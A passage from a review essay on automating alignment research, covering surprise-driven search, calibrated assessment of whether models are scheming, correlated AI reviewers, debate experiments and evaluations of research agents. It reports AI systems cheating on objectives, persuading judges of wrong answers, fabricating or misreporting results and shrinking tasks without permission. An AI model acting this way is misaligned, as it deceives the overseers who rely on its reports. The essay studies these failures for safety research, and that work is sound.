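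In the other two columns, people rated the hypotheses from all four searches as about equally interesting and useful. Agarwal and colleagues infer that interest and usefulness are too subjective to guide a search. The ratings are also consistent with surprising hypotheses being no more worthwhile than the others.

A year later, the same group pointed out that AutoDiscovery could be rewarded repeatedly for variations on one finding, because it compared every result with the model's original beliefs. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) let the model see related earlier results before it stated its belief. About 54% of the original surprises disappeared, and new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared, for a net reduction of 37.5%. Human experts thought earlier results were informative about 13 of 44 supposedly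 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

Rewarding the search only for results that were still surprising after this update barely changed how many such results it found. The researchers had to change how the search chose its next hypothesis, making it skip candidates on which earlier results had already shifted the model's belief and prefer candidates unlike anything tested before. Together these changes produced 30.6% more surprises by the stricter measure. Novelty was therefore a useful supplement to surprise here, though nobody tested whether the additional findings mattered to scientists.

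### Novelty as a filter on alignment methods

Chen and colleagues tried adding novelty to a search that already had a goal. Their agents looked for ways to train alignment failures out of small models, and tended to settle on one familiar approach for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse responses.

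In two extra runs, a Claude model with web access rated each proposal from 1 to 100 for surprise, based on whether a researcher who knew the literature would predictably have thought of it. The agents could train a model only if the proposal scored above 60, but they could resubmit as often as they liked. Benchmark results still determined which method won. This reverses the roles in novelty search with a minimal criterion, which removes candidates that fail the criterion and ranks the rest by novelty.

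| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the usual winner | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the winner with the filter | 64 | 66 |
| Novelty of the human idea | 36 | 41 |
| Benchmark score with the filter | Better | About the same |
| Safety in open-ended audits with the filter | Worse | Much better |

The increase in novelty comes partly from the filter, which removed everything the judge rated 60 or below. The audits are more informative because the agents did not optimise for them. The new method was much safer than the usual winner on power seeking, in conversations of every length tested. It was only slightly safer than the untrained model on sycophancy, even though its benchmark score had improved.

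Each failure had only one filtered run, so either result could be due to chance. In the agents' ordinary runs, scores kept rising while the diversity of ideas stayed flat or declined slightly, which does not suggest that a lack of variety was holding the agents back. Chen and colleagues conclude that novelty can lead a search to stronger methods but does not guarantee that those methods will generalise. Novelty seems most useful to a laboratory as a way to generate additional candidates, provided the laboratory then tests them on something else.

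### The case against looking for better proxies

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues, including Lehman, extend Lehman and Stanley's argument to automated science. They argue that every improved proxy leads to new ways of gaming it, and that automated checks can be gamed too. Even a carefully written objective may prevent the exploration that leads to unexpected abilities. They therefore suggest that finding better proxies may not be enough.

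In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual quantum optics experiments at random and reported those that produced a certain kind of entanglement. When an arrangement was useful, the program stored it as a component for later designs, which made it a stepping stone in Lehman and Stanley's sense. Krenn thought the available equipment could produce entanglement in at most nine dimensions, but within a week the program had found a design with ten. The search still needed a criterion for what to report and an accurate simulation to show that the result was real.

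Search with a fixed objective can also produce surprising results. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, used a language model to write programs that construct cap sets, which are sets of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Its objective was simply to find larger valid sets, yet the sets it found surprised its developers. After they noticed a symmetry in its programs and restricted the search to it, FunSearch produced the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound on the size of cap sets. Researcher Alex Novikov described its creativity as "a product of hill climbing in the code space". FunSearch also produced attempts to cheat, including one that involved altering the reference answer in the computer's memory. But the objective was not a poor proxy, because the mathematicians wanted exactly what it measured, a larger valid cap set.

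A fixed objective does not always prevent discovery, and the argument for abandoning one is strongest where the available measure is a poor guide to the aim. But the alternatives are also measures. EURISKO, Rainbow Teaming and AutoDiscovery based their rewards on worth, a classifier and beliefs respectively, and each rewarded something other than a valuable finding. The 2026 AutoDiscovery result supports part of the argument, because a more accurate reward did not help until the researchers also changed how the search explored.

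Surprise has a particular drawback in alignment research, where some of the most important results are the ones everybody hopes to see. Suppose a laboratory is 90% sure that a model is honest, and a careful investigation raises this to 95%. The laboratory may need that evidence before releasing the model, but a search that rewards surprise would assign the result almost no value.

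## Judging research that has no reliable test

Before a laboratory releases a powerful model, it needs evidence that the model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues call the judgement based on this evidence an overall safety assessment. They argue that automated research could produce an assessment that is convincing but badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

In one possible programme, each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. Agents and human researchers look for ways to align the next model, then estimate the probability that it is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, the laboratory deploys the new model, which then helps to assess its own successor. A mistake at one stage can therefore affect every later one.

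### The argument, premise by premise

1. The laboratory needs an estimate that shows a low risk and is also calibrated. If it gave many models a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred of them should really be scheming.
2. Nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced model is scheming. The laboratory can't safely put the model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does.
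3. Researchers therefore study proxies. They run honesty tests, examine the model's internal activity, and experiment on "model organisms", which are models they have deliberately trained to have a flaw. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about the real model, and combine the results into one probability.
4. Human judgement is systematically flawed on both of these tasks. Agents that learn from human judgement will pick up its flaws, and human reviewers will tend to miss the same errors.
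5. The assessment can therefore contain errors that nobody notices. Some studies may be wrong, or people may combine correct studies in the wrong way.
6. In most fields, later research or experience exposes such errors. In alignment, the laboratory may find out only after it has deployed a dangerous model.

The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute, because the evidence for it is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues rely on cases from the history of science, such as the luminiferous aether, and on fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test and errors last longer. Si and colleagues found that experts' early ratings barely predicted which research ideas would succeed. This also supports the premise, though the ideas were about prompting language models.

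Bowkis and colleagues conclude that this failure could happen, but they don't estimate how likely it is. They set aside two other ways the programme could fail. A scheming agent might sabotage the research, or the researchers might find no way to align the next model, in which case the laboratory would at least know that it had failed.

### Why mistakes in AI research may be harder to spot

Human alignment research also contains undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in agents' research will be harder for reviewers to catch.

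First, optimisation pressure can raise the share of errors that reviewers miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's drafts contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. Training the agent to win their approval removes 70 of the noticeable errors and none of the others. The work is much better, with only 30 errors, but reviewers would miss 20 of them. The share they would miss has risen from a fifth to two thirds, so a reviewer who trusts work because they find few mistakes in it will trust it too much.

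Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the name could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so information about a test could leak in ways that a human reviewer would not think to check.

The other three reasons concern the research as a whole. Agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes in many papers. They can also produce far more papers than people can review carefully. Finally, a solution for very powerful models might depend on concepts that people cannot follow, so even careful reading would not reveal an error.

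Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current models' work are still fairly easy to catch. Other researchers have tested the claim about shared mistakes more directly than the other claims, and such mistakes can change a safety assessment by a large factor.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and the theory is wrong, the real risk of scheming is much higher than the papers seem to show. Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how large the effect can be.

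Suppose that a study gives a good result with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is scheming. Each good result then favours safety by three to one. The laboratory starts with even odds, and all ten studies give good results. If the studies are independent, the ratios multiply:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{scheming})} = 3^{10} = 59{,}049.$$

This leaves a 0.002% chance that the model is scheming.

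Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption, for example that the model can't tell a test from real use. If the assumption is false, each study gives a good result 90% of the time whether or not the model is scheming. The probability of ten good results is then

$$P(\text{ten good} \mid \text{safe}) = 0.9^{10} = 0.349,$$

$$P(\text{ten good} \mid \text{scheming}) = 0.9 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.9^{10} = 0.035.$$

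By Bayes' rule, the chance of scheming is 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.349), or about 9%. That is more than 5,000 times the first estimate, although the study results are the same.

| Number of good results | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming with a 10% chance of a shared false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
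| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

After about five studies, more studies of the same kind are almost worthless. But if a researcher investigated the assumption itself and reduced the chance that it was false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would drop to about 1%.

A laboratory may not know which assumptions its studies share. Some dependencies are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique, but comparing papers in pairs can miss others. For example, if two results are fair coin tosses and a third records whether they matched, any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the remaining one. Dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

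Using different AI models as reviewers may not help much. If the errors of $n$ reviewers have an average correlation of $\rho$, a common approximation is that the group is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent reviewers. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the researchers behind *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine leading AI judges from seven model families amounted to only about two independent votes. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, averaging 0.77, between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions. Three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Among human forecasters the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3, so three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

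Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) presents evidence that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. It is less clear whether using reviewers from several companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one.

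A laboratory could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, which would simplify the dependencies, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using Bayesian belief networks, borrowed from safety engineering, to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which would be scored by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone. People would have less to check, but if the original papers shared a false assumption, new studies that scored well would probably reproduce it.

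### Training on easier tasks

Since human approval is an unreliable training signal for these tasks, Bowkis and colleagues discuss two alternatives. One is to train agents on an easier task (a training proxy), such as predicting the outcomes of alignment experiments, and hope that they also learn the real task, such as predicting whether a model will scheme once people are using it.

This requires three things to be true:

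1. Agents that do well on the easier task also do well on the real one.
2. The two tasks stay linked in this way when the agent moves from training to actual use.
3. The agent's performance itself survives the move.

The second and third conditions worry Bowkis and colleagues less, because a developer can keep training an agent on data from actual use. The first is difficult because nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without some way of judging the real task. The method needs a reliable criterion only for the easier task, but checking that it worked brings back the original problem of having no such criterion for the real one.

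Some people expect that training models on a widening range of checkable tasks will eventually give them good general judgement. Models' skill at writing is weak evidence for this, because they may have learned it from reliable human feedback instead.

A developer could instead try to predict when skills carry over. Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can check only the first two. If an agent trained on level 1 also does well on level 2, this is some evidence that training on level 2 would prepare it for level 3. The evidence is weaker if level 3 is different in kind, and useless if the agent is scheming, because such an agent might behave well only where people can check.

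### Debate and decomposition

The other approach is scalable oversight, which tries to make the difficult task itself easier to judge. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person, or a weaker model, decides who is right. A debate about a safety assessment might go as follows:

1. One system defends the assessment and divides its reasoning into ten supporting claims.
2. The other system picks the claim it considers false.
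3. The defender divides that claim into ten smaller ones, and the critic picks again.
4. They continue until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle, such as whether a particular transcript contains a lie.

After three rounds of division there are 1,000 small claims, but the judge has to examine only one. If the assessment is wrong, at least one claim at each level must be false, so a capable critic should be able to lead the judge to a false small claim.

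Debate works only if the question has a right answer that an argument can establish. In the original theory of debate, a judge who can solve only problems in P, the class that computers can solve efficiently, can in principle check answers to problems in PSPACE, a class thought to include much harder ones. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that work on scalable oversight generally assumes there is a way to certify whether an answer is correct. Debate helps a judge apply a criterion for correctness, but does not supply one for a question like "how honest is honest enough?"

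A debater who never says anything false may still mislead the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the way someone frames true evidence affects how people interpret it.

Recursive reward modelling also builds up from simpler judgements:

1. People rate an agent's work on tasks they can judge, and a reward model learns to predict their ratings.
2. Agents trained with that reward model help people judge harder work. For example, one might check the code of an experiment while another looks for conflicting results.
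3. A new reward model learns from these assisted ratings, developers train new agents with it, and the process repeats.

This approach assumes that people with this help can recognise good work at every level. If their ratings are systematically wrong at one level, the next reward model will learn the mistake.

In iterated amplification, a related method, a person divides a question into parts, AI assistants answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole process. The person needs to know how to divide the question and how to combine the answers.

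Bowkis and colleagues consider all of these methods incomplete for two reasons. First, some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. For example, experts could easily disagree about how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to whether the next model is scheming. Dividing the task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows whether that holds for alignment research.

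Second, these methods assume that the answers are easy to combine. A debate treats the conclusion as a deduction from smaller claims, so one false claim defeats it. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another. In the example of the ten studies, a critic could point out the shared assumption, but the judge would then have to decide whether it has a 1% or a 10% chance of being false, and the final risk depends almost entirely on that number.

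Simpler measures, such as choosing reviewers carefully or designing better interfaces for them, would also improve human judgement. Bowkis and colleagues recommend these measures but doubt they would be enough.

### What oversight experiments have found

Recent experiments with people suggest that debate can help modestly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to judge claims about scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know about, such as mirror life. Each person had to choose between a true and a false statement, and about half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Most participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A comparison group questioned a single "consultant" model that argued for one of the statements, possibly the false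 one.

| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvements from debate were statistically significant for people and for GPT-5.2, but the decline for Claude Sonnet 4 was not. Guessing would give 50%, so individuals were still only slightly better than chance after the debate. When people were at least 85% confident afterwards, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of the answers were given with that much confidence.

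The group result came from combining individual answers without discussion. When people discussed the debates with one another, their accuracy stayed about the same. In panels of three identical AI judges, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one 18% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges switched more often when they were wrong than when they were right. A laboratory that uses several reviewers should therefore probably collect their votes before they talk.

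Debate can also be used in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge of wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the model also learned to criticise its own solutions in a debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

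The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. A sound objection to a piece of research can take pages to explain, so such a limit could be a serious handicap there.

Adding a critic helps a judge only under some conditions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles. For three pairs, debate improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. For the other two, it made no difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. A single round of criticism gave nearly all of the benefit.

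People may also find it hard to use help from an AI system that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged such a system's answers, and concludes that it was hard to give them useful help.

All of these experiments used questions with known answers because the researchers needed them to measure accuracy. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) finds that the evidence for rewards that do not depend on human ratings comes mostly from mathematics and code. Elasky and colleagues call transfer to fuzzier fields a hypothesis for further work. Carro and colleagues came closest to the situation in alignment because their judges lacked expertise, but experts could have answered every question.

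### Outcomes that are unsafe to test

A researcher who can't judge an idea can often try it and see what happens. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, argues that alignment research may lack tasks where this is safe. Direct tests tend to be informative but dangerous, while safe tests are less direct. Similarly, giving an untested drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may show little about its effect on people.

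Griffin compares this with training an AI system to make money. A developer could reward it for profits in a simulated trading account, then in a real one, and finally for the value of a whole company. Each test is more direct and riskier than the last, but a reckless company could survive even the riskiest and get some feedback from it. Research on AI capabilities also gets feedback, because a good idea eventually improves benchmark results. For alignment, however, the equivalent would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and correct the system afterwards.

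If so, agents may learn to do capabilities research faster than alignment research. Griffin worries that if this difference persisted while AI systems improved their successors, automated alignment could fail even though the problem was solvable in principle. He says the argument depends on how much experiments on current models teach us about superhuman ones, and on how gradually models improve. If each model were only slightly more capable than the last, experience with the earlier model would be a fairly direct and reasonably safe test.

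*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* presents the opposing view. An expert can judge whether an alignment paper is technically correct, or whether a tool works under stated assumptions, about as well as in any other field. Only the last step, judging whether the work will make a superintelligent system safe, is unusually difficult. Other fields can't train agents on their final goals either, because nobody can wait to find out whether an idea cures Alzheimer's disease before updating a model. Even in machine learning, researchers often choose a benchmark that turns out not to matter. AI companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to develop better ways of judging research, which could also work for alignment.

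This is a good answer to the claim that alignment research is uniquely hard to train for, but a less convincing one to the worry about correcting mistakes. When a drug that looked promising in the laboratory fails in a clinical trial, researchers can revise their ideas, but a mistaken safety assessment might leave no one able to do so. Carlsmith also sees some comfort in the comparison with other sciences, but warns that companies might solve the general problem too late, after automated capabilities research has produced much more dangerous systems.

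### From empirical to conceptual research

Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful, because he thinks that research people can test could help them judge research they can't. He proposes roughly the following route:

1. Automate empirical alignment research.
2. Use the resulting agents to run large numbers of experiments on methods of evaluation, such as debate and decomposition, in areas where the answers are known.
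3. Use the methods that worked to evaluate conceptual research, such as new threat models and arguments about safety, and so automate that as well.

He suggests several experiments for the second step. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities could reach them with the model's help. They could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether debate helps those people spot the mistakes. They could ask models to forecast events that happened after their training data ends, or to predict what will happen in a simulated society.

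The agents could also study how AI systems behave and what goes on inside them. This would help with what Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation, which judges research by the process that produced it. Output-focused evaluation examines the research itself, and in practice people usually combine the two. For example, a manager reviewing a program may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee has hidden, so the review is more reassuring if the manager has good reason to think the employee is honest.

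The first two steps need little conceptual research, so the route is not circular, but it still depends on generalisation. A method that helps people find planted mistakes may not help them find mistakes that nobody knew how to plant. Carlsmith admits that known answers are scarcest in philosophy and futurism, the fields most like conceptual alignment research. He also doubts that a large team of untrained people could evaluate new work in string theory, however well the task was divided. But his immediate aim is only to evaluate research as good as that of the best human experts, which is much easier than judging the work of a superintelligence.

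### Test beds with known answers

Bowkis and colleagues agree that researchers should test evaluation methods where the truth is known, and they propose two kinds of test bed. One uses tasks that experts can judge but novices can't. Novices would evaluate a piece of research with and without a method such as debate, and researchers would compare their verdicts with the experts'. Carro and colleagues' experiment was a simple version of this, with short factual claims instead of research.

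Researchers could also evaluate an agent on a project that people completed after the agent's training data ends. The agent would receive the project's early notes, code and meeting records, and try to continue the work. Researchers could then compare its decisions and conclusions with those of the original team. Older models could be tested on more projects, because their training data ends earlier, but they are also weaker researchers.

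Other tests would address parts of the problem. Forecasting groups of related events would test whether an agent can combine correlated evidence. In a red team exercise, one team would have an agent hide errors in a set of papers, and another team would use its own AI assistance to try to find them.

Model organisms are another source of known answers. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, recommends testing whole training procedures on them before using those procedures where nobody can check the result. It also warns that the misaligned behaviour researchers have found so far has been the easy kind, because current models often reveal their intentions in their written reasoning.

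The choice of test bed also affects which errors researchers can discover. Experts are a poor source of truth when a whole field is mistaken. In 1880, for example, a test based on physicists' verdicts would have penalised a novice who doubted the aether. Completed research is less vulnerable because later evidence has had some time to correct the experts. However, it includes only questions that somebody found a way to answer.

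## How agents perform when the goal is left open

One way to test an agent on research without a score is to give it a question whose answer people have found but not yet published. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers who had written those papers graded the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but these reviewers rejected both of the resulting papers.

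### Two unpublished questions

The "Personas" question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into traits, measure them, and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The agent had to provide a method for changing behaviour through the weights, evidence about whether the traits are independent, and at least one test on a behaviour it had not trained for directly.

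In the "TabPFN" question, the agent had to design a detector for drops in the accuracy of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. Its accuracy can fall when new data differ from its examples, and the correct answers often arrive too late to reveal the problem. The detector had to respond to real drops in accuracy but not to harmless changes in the data, and it had to depend on some feature particular to this kind of model.

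These assignments leave less open than "find out whether this model is honest", because they specify what a solution must contain. One could even score the alarm by how well it separates harmful changes from harmless ones. But the assignments don't specify how good the answer has to be. The agents knew only that the paper should be worthy of a top conference and that reviewers would use the NeurIPS form. That standard is demanding but imprecise. In both 2014 and 2021, two NeurIPS committees reviewed a shared set of papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

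Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with rented GPUs, web access and $3,000 for model use. It had five days, which the researchers later extended to six. It could send drafts to an AI reviewer that received only the finished paper, and to three outside reviewing tools.

The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The reviewers found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but Si and colleagues' experiment suggests that early impressions of an idea do not reliably predict how it will turn out.

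### Why the reviewers rejected the papers

The Personas paper scored 2 out of 6. Its five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) seemed hand-picked, and the results did not hold when the agent tried ten. The agent measured traits mainly by counting words associated with them. David Africa, the reviewer, pointed out that this could be circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words. By the paper's own account, changing the weights also worked no better than an existing method that changes the model's internal activity.

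The TabPFN paper scored 1. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, compared this to proving a general claim by example. The agent's fallback detector used only the model's outputs and largely repeated earlier methods. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes in data but 0.60 on real ones.

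Kirgis and colleagues blame the agents' poor results on five recurring weaknesses: poor judgement about what is publishable, uncreative responses to problems, reluctance to abandon failing approaches, poor use of time and money, and forgotten instructions. The table sorts the specific faults by whether the agent carried out its plan badly, chose a bad plan, or changed its goal.

| Kind of failure | Personas | TabPFN |
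|---|---|---|
| Execution | Over the page limit, no charts of results, nearly two thirds of the model budget unspent | Over the page limit, full of irrelevant engineering detail, 59% of the model budget unspent |
| Judgement | Hand-picked traits, a circular measure, two of three planned methods dropped after five hours | Six approaches rejected within 14 hours, mostly on artificial data |
| Goal | Claimed to measure traits instead of controlling them | Argued that no detector could exist instead of building one |

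The execution faults look the easiest to fix, but fixing them would not have been enough to make either paper succeed. The other two kinds of fault are harder to tell apart because both agents lowered their aims after their first plans failed. The set-up may have encouraged this, since every run had to end with a paper and the TabPFN agent could not simply report that it had found no detector.

The agents had a usable standard in their AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and whose final reviews raised most of the experts' main objections. For example, it told the TabPFN agent that the failure of six signals did not establish that none would work. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave minor comments as much weight as fatal ones. This suggests that their main difficulty was acting on the reviewer's verdicts. These results don't show that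 an AI reviewer can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

One of Africa's comments does concern specification. He noted that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, though he would have left this remark out of a formal review. His team wanted a map of personalities that people could search and optimise over when training future models. His team had helped write the assignment, but it did not mention this purpose.

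Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether their software had limited the first agent. The new agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It improved on the first agent by finding a real dataset in which the data had changed, but it again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. Kirgis and colleagues report no score from the original authors for this run.

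Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Such bias might have led the reviewers to reject a borderline paper, but these papers were not borderline.

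### When scientists state the conditions in full

If agents fail mainly because they don't know what counts as success, telling them should help. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions each must meet to succeed. The agents received all the conditions and the original paper with its code and data, and they had no time limit.

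The 15 tasks still required some choices about what to investigate. About half were exploratory, and for these the agent had to work out which experiment would answer the question. One example was finding how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate.

Nine agents attempted every task. None of their 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check on research integrity. In 90 submissions, the paper did not match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and in 68 the paper described work the agent had not done. GPT-6 Astra did best on the integrity check, with 11 of its 15 submissions passing.

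Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their two main runs, possibly because their lead agent had instructions to double-check its helpers and caught all five results the helpers invented or misreported. Lee and colleagues also used a stricter standard, under which a submission failed if it broke any one integrity condition.

A review of the records of 64 submissions for errors found that in 58, the agent had accepted weak evidence that its work was complete. Claude Fable 5, for example, wrote a program to check that it had run every planned experiment, but took the list of experiments from its launch script instead of its plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although the agent had never scheduled four of the planned runs. In 34 submissions, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and carried on anyway. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task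 without permission, which shows that agents can change the goal even when it is written down for them.

The score of zero understates the agents' performance because missing one condition was enough to fail a submission. For example, an agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 40 conditions would meet all of them only 13% of the time ($0.95^{40} = 0.13$). Submissions also failed more often for inadequate files or records, such as a missing timestamped plan (128 submissions), than for missing the scientists' research targets (83). If the pass mark for the success conditions were 90%, GPT-6 Astra would have passed 4 of 15 tasks.

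The grading has other weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-performing agent. Claude Opus 5 drafted the detailed criteria from the scientists' answers, though the scientists made 112 edits to them. No human team attempted the tasks, so some of the targets may be impossible. Even so, the result is fairly strong evidence that current agents can't complete research like this even when the criteria are stated in full. Lee and colleagues did not run the same tasks without the conditions, so they can't say how much the conditions helped.

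### When agents choose the question

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) leaves more of the goal open. The instructions describe a broad area in a sentence or two, and the agent writes at least 12 candidate questions. It then checks them for known faults (such as an answer that follows from the definitions), gets a critique from another model, and chooses a question using its own scores.

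All five evaluation runs produced a complete paper, and Fujimura reports all five. AI reviewers given only the papers rated them at or near the standard of a conference workshop, which is usually lower than that of the main conference. Such ratings are weak evidence of quality. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, one of the reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that the experts later rejected.

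The 13 development runs are more informative about goals, because small changes in wording coincided with large changes in what the agents chose to study.

| What the instructions included | What the agent proposed |
|---|---|
| No research area | Two questions; it chose a classical probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes |
| Computer science, for readers who are future AI research agents | 16 of 19 questions about AI behaviour or research practice |
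| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | 11 of 15 questions about computer systems |
| A hint to study societal problems with open data | 14 of 15 questions about societal problems |

In another run, 7 of 15 questions concerned compression, storage and similar topics. Fujimura suspects that the agent took these topics from the limits on its own computing resources. The model and other instructions also changed between runs, so the comparison is not controlled. But it suggests that an agent without a clear goal may adopt a goal from incidental details of its instructions.

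### How much of an expert's standard a test omits

In software development, researchers can evaluate the same work with automated tests and expert review. An early comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed every test, they judged none ready to use. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the time the original developers took to complete the whole task.

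METR (2026) then ran a larger and fairer comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. Four project maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

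After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or did not solve the problem. The tests therefore missed much of what the maintainers required, including some of what the tests were supposed to measure. The maintainers' standard is also somewhat imprecise, since they rejected nearly a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted.

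METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer normally revises a change after review. Clearer instructions about code quality might remove many of the faults. The study also includes no model newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

### Mathematics as a mixed case

Mathematicians can settle whether a proof is correct by writing it in a formal language and checking every step with a program called a proof assistant. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses the proof assistant Lean to test AI systems on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each system has a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%.

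A problem with a complete success criterion can still be hard, but the low score doesn't mean that the remaining problems were out of reach. Each model gets only one attempt per problem and 72 hours of working time. According to Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, 17 of the 68 problems now have solutions, counting those found by anyone, with or without AI.

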